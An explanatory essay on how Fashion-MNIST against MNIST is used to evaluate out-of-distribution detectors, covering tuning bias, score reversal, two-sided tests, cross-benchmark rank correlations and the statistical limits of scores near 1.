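A detector with adjustable settings must be tuned on some unfamiliar images, and the choice of images affects the result. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, tested this with seven image datasets (including Fashion-MNIST, MNIST and NotMNIST) and two kinds of random noise. They fitted each detector using one familiar and one unfamiliar dataset, then tested it on a third.

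A network trained directly to separate the familiar dataset from one unfamiliar dataset did so almost perfectly. On a second unfamiliar dataset, its average accuracy fell to 68%, where guessing would give 50%. Scores on the first unfamiliar dataset tended to overstate accuracy most for methods with more freedom to adapt to it. These results are averages over 308 combinations of datasets, so they don't give a figure for Fashion-MNIST and MNIST specifically.

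To tune the likelihood ratio, Ren and colleagues tried nine combinations of μ (the share of randomised pixels) and the weight penalty, and kept the one with the best AUROC on the NotMNIST letters. For users without such a dataset, they repeated the selection using clothing images with 2% of the pixels randomised (about 16 per image) in place of the letters. The table shows results from one run.

| Images used to choose the settings | μ | Weight penalty | AUROC, letters | AUROC, altered clothes | AUROC, MNIST |
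|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotMNIST letters | 0.3 | 100 | 0.798 | 0.857 | 0.996 |
| Altered clothes | 0.1 | 100 | 0.414 | 0.989 | 0.958 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that the settings are easy to tune. That is fair for MNIST, where both choices work well, but not for the letters, where scores for the nine combinations range from 0.358 to 0.798. The combination chosen on altered clothing images scores worse than chance on the letters but 0.958 on MNIST. The score on the validation OOD set is therefore a poor guide to the score on MNIST, even when it leads to a good choice of settings.

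Tuning on NotMNIST letters instead of altered images of clothes cut the share of garment–digit pairs ranked in the wrong order from 4.2% to 0.4%. Some of that gain may come from the similarity between NotMNIST and MNIST, which both contain isolated written symbols in small greyscale images. Someone who tunes on letters assumes that the unfamiliar inputs will also be symbols of this kind, and a real user may have no reason to assume that.

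Van Amersfoort and colleagues also used NotMNIST to set the strength of DUQ's gradient penalty. They write that the best result on NotMNIST coincides with the best on MNIST, but two strengths tied on NotMNIST. Choosing between them by accuracy on Fashion-MNIST would select the one that also did better on MNIST. They acknowledge that settings chosen on one OOD set won't always suit another.

For CIFAR-10, "Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network" dropped the third dataset and chose the gradient penalty by how well DUQ's uncertainty separated correct from incorrect predictions on in-distribution images. The paper prefers this method because nobody has a representative set of, for example, medical scans showing diseases that doctors haven't seen yet. Density models can't use it because they don't predict classes.

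Choosing settings on MNIST itself is the clearest mistake. Part of the resulting gain comes from adapting to digits, and the rest is luck. Suppose seven settings are equally good and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.007, the figure for DUQ at its best setting. The best of seven single runs will then be about 0.009 too high on average, more than the 0.007 DUQ gained from its penalty.

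The number of settings tried also varies between methods in the same table. Ren and colleagues searched 45 combinations for ODIN, nine for the likelihood ratio and none for the top class probability. Even with a fair validation set, the first two methods had more chances to improve.

### Reversing the score after seeing the result

The experimenter also chooses the direction of a score. Reversing Ren and colleagues' plain likelihood score raises its AUROC from 0.089 to 0.911, but the experimenter needs the digits to learn that unfamiliar images will have high likelihoods, because the clothing images don't show this.

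Tuning on a validation set wouldn't necessarily show whether high or low scores should count as out-of-distribution. Plain likelihood under Choi and colleagues' variational autoencoder detects the NotMNIST letters almost perfectly, so someone tuning on those letters would keep treating low likelihood as out-of-distribution and then fail on the MNIST digits. Choosing the direction after seeing the test results guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.5, even for a score that is pure noise.

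A two-sided test avoids the choice by flagging images with unusually high or unusually low likelihoods. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* tests a version based on ranks:

T(x) = | (number of training images no more likely than x) − N/2 |

N is the number of training images. If N is 10,000, an image more likely than 9,900 of them scores 4,900, and so does an image more likely than only 100 of them. An image in the middle of the ranking scores 0. The rule needs only images of clothes, and it stays the same whatever the unfamiliar images are.

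The table gives AUROCs for RealNVP trained on clothes. The reversed scores are 1 minus the plain ones.

| OOD set | Plain likelihood | Reversed | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Omniglot | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| KMNIST | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Rotated clothes | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The two-sided test loses some accuracy on digits because it also flags the garments with the lowest likelihoods. If a digit has a higher likelihood than a fraction u of the garments, the test ranks it as more unusual than a random garment with probability |2u − 1|. The average u is 0.90, which predicts an AUROC of at least 0.80, close to the measured 0.78. The shortfall may arise because the test ranks images against training garments, not test garments. The same calculation for Ren and colleagues' model gives at least 0.82, which is a fairer figure than 0.911 for how well its likelihood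 can detect digits without prior knowledge of them.

On rotated clothes, the two-sided test is worse than plain likelihood but much better than the reversed score. It can't help with KMNIST, because the characters' likelihoods overlap with the clothes' likelihoods on both sides.

Shafaei and colleagues used a two-sided rule for autoencoders, which compress an image and try to reconstruct it. Reconstruction error normally counts as a sign of unfamiliarity, but they found that unfamiliar images could have errors that were either too high or too low. Their detector therefore flags an image with error e if

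(e − μ)² > τ

where μ is now the centre of the accepted range. The error measure itself can favour simple images. One of the two they used, binary cross-entropy, gives a perfectly reconstructed mid-grey pixel an error of 0.69 nats and a perfectly reconstructed black pixel an error of zero. A digit can therefore get a lower error than a garment even if the autoencoder reproduces both exactly.

The two-sided rule improved accuracy, but it depends more on the OOD data than the rank test does. The detector's threshold parameters were fitted using the validation OOD set, whereas the rank test's centre comes from the training images alone.

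## Does a high score on this pair predict good detection on other data?

A detector that scores very low on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST will probably do poorly on other data too. Among detectors that do reasonably well on the pair, though, their ranking is a poor guide to how they will rank on other data.

The most direct evidence comes from Ren and colleagues, who ran the same methods on this pair and two other tests. One was the colour pair, CIFAR-10 against SVHN. For the other, they trained on DNA fragments from ten classes of bacteria known before 2011 and used 60 classes first discovered after 2016 as the OOD set. The table gives the AUROCs. They retrained the models for each test, so it compares methods rather than individual trained models.

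| Detector | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Bacterial DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.994 | 0.930 | 0.755 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.942 | 0.728 | 0.525 |
| Equal probabilities on altered inputs | 0.904 | 0.809 | 0.669 |
| Extra class for altered inputs | 0.877 | 0.923 | 0.652 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.839 | 0.937 | 0.682 |
| ODIN (adjusted for DNA) | 0.752 | 0.938 | 0.697 |
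| Entropy | 0.746 | 0.920 | 0.634 |
| Top class probability | 0.734 | 0.910 | 0.634 |
| Classifier for altered inputs | 0.455 | 0.508 | 0.635 |
| WAIC | 0.221 | 0.146 | 0.628 |
| Plain likelihood | 0.089 | 0.095 | 0.626 |

The three detectors that fail on the greyscale pair, Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, also fail on the colour pair. For the other eight, the order on the greyscale pair predicts little of the order on the colour pair or on DNA. Rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the methods in the same order, −1 when the order is reversed, and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. For these eight, it is −0.17 between the greyscale and colour pairs and 0.28 between the greyscale pair and DNA. The colour pair predicts the DNA order better, with a correlation of 0.78.

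With only eight methods, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation above 0.74 or below −0.74 about one time in twenty. Six of the eight methods also score within 0.03 of each other on the colour pair, so their order there is partly due to chance.

The likelihood ratio method ranks first on both the Fashion-MNIST/MNIST pair and DNA data, but its score on the image pair poorly predicts how well it works on DNA. At a threshold that accepts 80% of in-distribution inputs, it wrongly accepts 0.1% of the MNIST digits and 47% of the DNA fragments from bacteria not seen in training.

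Mahalanobis distance drops the most, from second place on this pair to last on the bacteria data, where it scores close to chance. Ren and colleagues suggest that this is because clothes and digits are very different, while the known and unknown bacteria are interleaved on the same family tree. That can't be the whole explanation, because animals and vehicles are also very different from house numbers, and its score drops to 0.728 on that pair.

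### Reversals on the colour pair

Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tested DUQ on both image pairs, using a three-layer network for the clothes and the larger ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Single softmax network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| DUQ without gradient penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
| DUQ with gradient penalty | 0.955 | 0.927 |
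| Ensemble of five | 0.861 | 0.933 |

DUQ scores much higher than the ensemble on the greyscale pair and 0.006 lower on the colour pair. The 0.006 difference is smaller than the variation between runs (0.013 for DUQ and 0.008 for the ensemble), so the two methods are roughly tied on the colour pair.

The reversal is clearer for DUQ without the penalty. Replacing the softmax layer with distances to centroids accounts for nearly all of DUQ's gain on clothes and digits, but lowers the score by 0.045 on the colour pair. DUQ beats a single softmax network on the colour pair only with the penalty.

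Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 is varied enough for the networks in an ensemble to learn different solutions. They also suspect that images within each class vary so much that DUQ, without the penalty, learns to map quite different images to the same centroid.

*Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports results for three versions of its detector, and their ranking on Fashion-MNIST and MNIST is reversed on the colour pair. On Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, the Gaussian mixture scored highest (0.826), followed by the flow (0.821) and nearest neighbours (0.693). On the colour pair, nearest neighbours scored highest (0.991), followed by the flow (0.967) and the mixture (0.955).

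The models in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* also score higher on the colour pair than on the greyscale pair, although a linear boundary completely separates only the greyscale pair. The full-covariance Gaussian scores 0.865 on the greyscale pair and 1.0 on the colour pair, and the larger masked autoregressive flow scores 0.735 and 1.0.

The Gaussian's score of 1.0 needs checking. Its average log-density was about 5,060 for CIFAR-10 test images and −199,300 for SVHN. Log-density falls by half the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the average squared distance must be about 409,000 larger for SVHN. For CIFAR-10 images it should be about 3,072, the number of pixel values, which makes the SVHN average more than a hundred times as large. That is surprising, because SVHN images have a similar mean and lower variance in every colour channel. A difference in how the two sets of files were processed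 could have caused it.

### How far away the unfamiliar data lie

Test data can be very different from the training data or nearly identical to it, and the Fashion-MNIST and MNIST pair covers only one degree of similarity. Two of these papers show how detection changes with similarity.

In the DNA test, Ren and colleagues measured the genetic distance from each of the 60 unknown classes to the nearest known one. More distant classes tended to be easier to detect. The correlation between distance and AUROC was 0.570 for the likelihood ratio and 0.277 for an ensemble of 20 classifiers, so distance accounts for about a third of the variation in AUROC for the likelihood ratio and a twelfth for the ensemble.

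*Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses age in the same way. It trains on brain scans of children aged 9 to 11 and treats scans of younger children as OOD. With the Gaussian mixture, the AUROC was 0.999 for one-year-olds, 0.997 for two-year-olds, 0.961 for four-year-olds and 0.950 for six-year-olds. All four are well above the same method's 0.826 on the Fashion-MNIST and MNIST pair, so a method with a mediocre score on the pair can still detect other OOD data well.

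The comparison method in that experiment was a classifier trained to separate the older children from the one-year-olds. It separated those two groups perfectly, but its AUROC on two-year-olds was only 0.648.

### Studies that compare many pairs

Shafaei and colleagues designed the three-dataset test described earlier to expose this kind of failure. They compared it with the usual two-dataset test on 46 pairs, measuring accuracy on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images.

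Every method did much worse on larger images than on small greyscale ones, and the simplest methods had the largest drops. One of these measures how far an image's pixels are from those of its nearest training images, without using a neural network. It matched or beat the other methods on the 784-pixel datasets, but its accuracy quickly approached chance on larger images. Thresholding an autoencoder's reconstruction error was nearly perfect when MNIST was the training set, but it got much worse on complex images. ODIN did best on the larger images, but its average accuracy was below 80%.

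The number of classes also mattered. CIFAR-100 has the same image size and number of images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, and most methods did much worse on it. Detection is therefore easier with Fashion-MNIST, both because its greyscale images are small and because it has only ten classes.

Accuracy also depends on the threshold, which Shafaei and colleagues set using one unfamiliar dataset before testing on another. A detector could rank the new images well and still lose accuracy because the threshold was wrong, so these results don't translate directly into AUROCs.

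Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) avoided the threshold problem in *No True State-of-the-Art?* by comparing AUROCs. They trained ResNet-34 models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and tested four detectors on 16 pairs of datasets, without tuning on OOD images. None of the pairs included Fashion-MNIST. Their own detector, POD, measures the average squared distance between a new image's features and those of stored images from each class. The table shows how often the first detector beat the second, with either all the training images or only 10% of them.

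| Comparison | Wins with all training images | Wins with 10% |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN over top class probability | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis over top class probability | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis over ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| POD over Mahalanobis | 4 of 16 | 10 of 16 |

Tajwar and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is inherently better than the others. Each method does lose on at least one pair, but 14 wins out of 16 is still useful information. The table also shows the risk of relying on one pair. When all the training images are used, a researcher who picked one of the 16 pairs at random would name the wrong overall winner one time in eight when comparing ODIN with the top class probability, and one time in four when comparing ODIN with Mahalanobis distance.

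The amount of training data matters as much as the choice of pair. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the poor results of Mahalanobis distance on small training sets to the difficulty of estimating a covariance matrix from few images. Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training images, so a good Mahalanobis score on this pair is weak evidence that the method will work with a few hundred.

They also constructed two small examples in which the ranking of the detectors depends only on where the unfamiliar points lie. In the first, the unfamiliar points are far from all the training data and from the border between the classes. A linear classifier's top class probability rises with distance from the border, so it gets an AUROC of 0 as a detector, while distance to the nearest training point gets 1. In the second, the unfamiliar points lie near the border, next to a few stray training points. The top class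 probability now gets 1 and the distance gets 0.325. Both classifiers label the familiar test points perfectly in both examples, so classification accuracy doesn't indicate which detector will work.

### Other unfamiliar images for the same model

An easier way to broaden the test is to keep the model trained on clothes and change only the OOD set. In the results from Choi and colleagues given earlier, the order of the seven combinations of density model and score on MNIST has a rank correlation of 0.39 with their order on the Japanese characters of KMNIST and −0.07 with their order on the NotMNIST letters. Most of them can't be ranked on Omniglot, because five of the seven reach 1.000. The seven combinations share two density models, so they are not independent, but even these similar-looking sets of written symbols clearly don't substitute for one another.

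Toure and Stephens report a more encouraging result. They calculated their four uncertainty scores for Fashion-MNIST against KMNIST and for a very different task, with intensive-care patients' records as the familiar data and newborns' records as the unfamiliar data.

| Score | Fashion-MNIST against KMNIST | Intensive care against newborns |
|---|---|---|
| Top class probability | 0.665 | 0.688 |
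| Total variance of the class probabilities | 0.710 | 0.778 |
| Mutual information | 0.724 | 0.802 |
| Variance divided by mean probability, summed over classes | 0.735 | 0.815 |

The scores rank in the same order on both tasks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last score approximates mutual information and the variance is closely related to both. When Toure and Stephens used an ensemble for the patient records, the order stayed the same, but the last three scores were nearly equal, at 0.750, 0.752 and 0.753.

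KMNIST leaves more room for improvement than MNIST for many detectors, so it is a useful additional test. Toure and Stephens also calculated the AUROC from the uncertainty about each clothing class alone, and it ranged from 0.537 for ankle boots to 0.683 for bags. The signal is therefore spread unevenly over the classes, and adding the uncertainties together helps.

### What differences can the test resolve near 1?

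Several detectors now score above 0.99 on clothes and digits. Two sources of chance limit how finely the test can rank them.

The first is the choice of test images. For an AUROC of A, with n images in each set, the standard error from this source is at most

√(A(1 − A) / n)

With A = 0.995 and n = 10,000, the standard error is at most about 0.0007. If two detectors have independent errors, chance alone is unlikely to produce a difference of about 0.002 between their scores. The test sets are therefore large enough to distinguish 0.994 from 0.997, if each trained model is treated as fixed.

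The second source is training, because a new run with different starting weights gives a different model. A claim about a method has to hold across runs. Ren and colleagues report 0.994 for the likelihood ratio, followed by 0.001 in brackets, which they describe as the standard error over ten runs. If so, single runs vary with a standard deviation of about 0.003, and one run of each method can't separate 0.994 from 0.997.

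The bracketed numbers may be standard deviations rather than standard errors, though. ODIN averages 0.938 on the colour pair, with 0.091 in brackets. If 0.091 were the standard error over ten runs, the standard deviation would be 0.29, but ten values between 0 and 1 with that average can't have a standard deviation above 0.26.

The number of runs a comparison needs depends on how much single runs vary. Detecting a true difference of 0.001 between two methods at two standard errors takes about 8 runs of each method if single runs vary by 0.001, and about 80 if they vary by 0.003. Few papers that report a score near 1 on this pair use close to 80 runs.

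Maximum scores can also hide large differences between methods. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* tests three versions of its method. All three score 1.000 when trained on SVHN and tested on each of three sets of photographs, but the best and worst differ by 0.133 when trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST.

When a detector wrongly accepts only a few digits, examining those digits is more informative than reporting the error rate to another decimal place. An error rate of 0.1% is about 10 images out of 10,000, and chance alone would often change that count by about three.

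### What recent work uses

Papers from 2025 and 2026 that still train on Fashion-MNIST tend to use it as one small test among several. *OOD Detection with immature Models* uses the standard pair to study early stopping, while *Beyond the Class Subspace* includes MNIST only as part of a larger pool. Toure and Stephens say they don't claim that any of their scores is a reliable OOD detector in general.

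Researchers who want a harder test often turn to ImageNet, whose photographs cover a thousand classes. These benchmarks bring their own problems, and overlapping classes are the most basic one. Suppose that a share c of the supposedly unfamiliar photographs actually show a training class. A perfect detector of new classes would treat those photographs as familiar, so its AUROC would be only

1 − c/2

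With 10% overlap, the maximum score is 0.95. A detector could score 0.97 only by rejecting some familiar objects for another reason, such as the style of the photograph. Smaller colour datasets have the same problem. Tajwar and colleagues excluded two of their 18 possible dataset pairs because the classes overlapped. Fashion-MNIST and MNIST have no classes in common, since one contains clothes and the other digits.

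Averages over many classes can also hide how much results vary by class and by network. *In or Out?* (2023), which aims to fix the evaluation of OOD detection on ImageNet, lists error rates for individual unfamiliar classes. With one network, a variant of the Mahalanobis score has an error rate of 47% on the caracal, a wild cat, compared with 79% for the top class probability. With another network, the two are almost equal, at 76% and 77%. Nearly every detector fails on some other classes and nearly every detector succeeds on others, so the average depends heavily on which classes the benchmark includes.

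Removing overlapping classes and matching the style of the photographs make a benchmark fairer, but they can remove most of the newer detectors' advantage, as they did in the matched ImageNet test described earlier.

### A cheap first check

The pair is still worth running because it is quick and can expose a gross failure. Ren and colleagues' PixelCNN++ for CIFAR-10 had five times as many filters per layer as their model for Fashion-MNIST, and they trained it for twelve times as many steps. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* could train its most flexible flow only on the greyscale images, because the flow would have needed too many parameters for the colour ones.

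In Ren and colleagues' table, discarding every detector with an AUROC below 0.7 on Fashion-MNIST and MNIST would have removed exactly the three that also failed on the colour pair. But the same cutoff would have discarded the nearest-neighbour version of multiscale score matching, which scored 0.693 on Fashion-MNIST and MNIST and 0.991 on the colour pair. A low score is therefore a reason to investigate a method rather than abandon it.

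A researcher who has already trained a model on Fashion-MNIST can also test it on KMNIST and the NotMNIST letters, which takes little more time than scoring the extra images. If the detector does well on MNIST but fails on either of the others, the researcher finds out before running a larger experiment.
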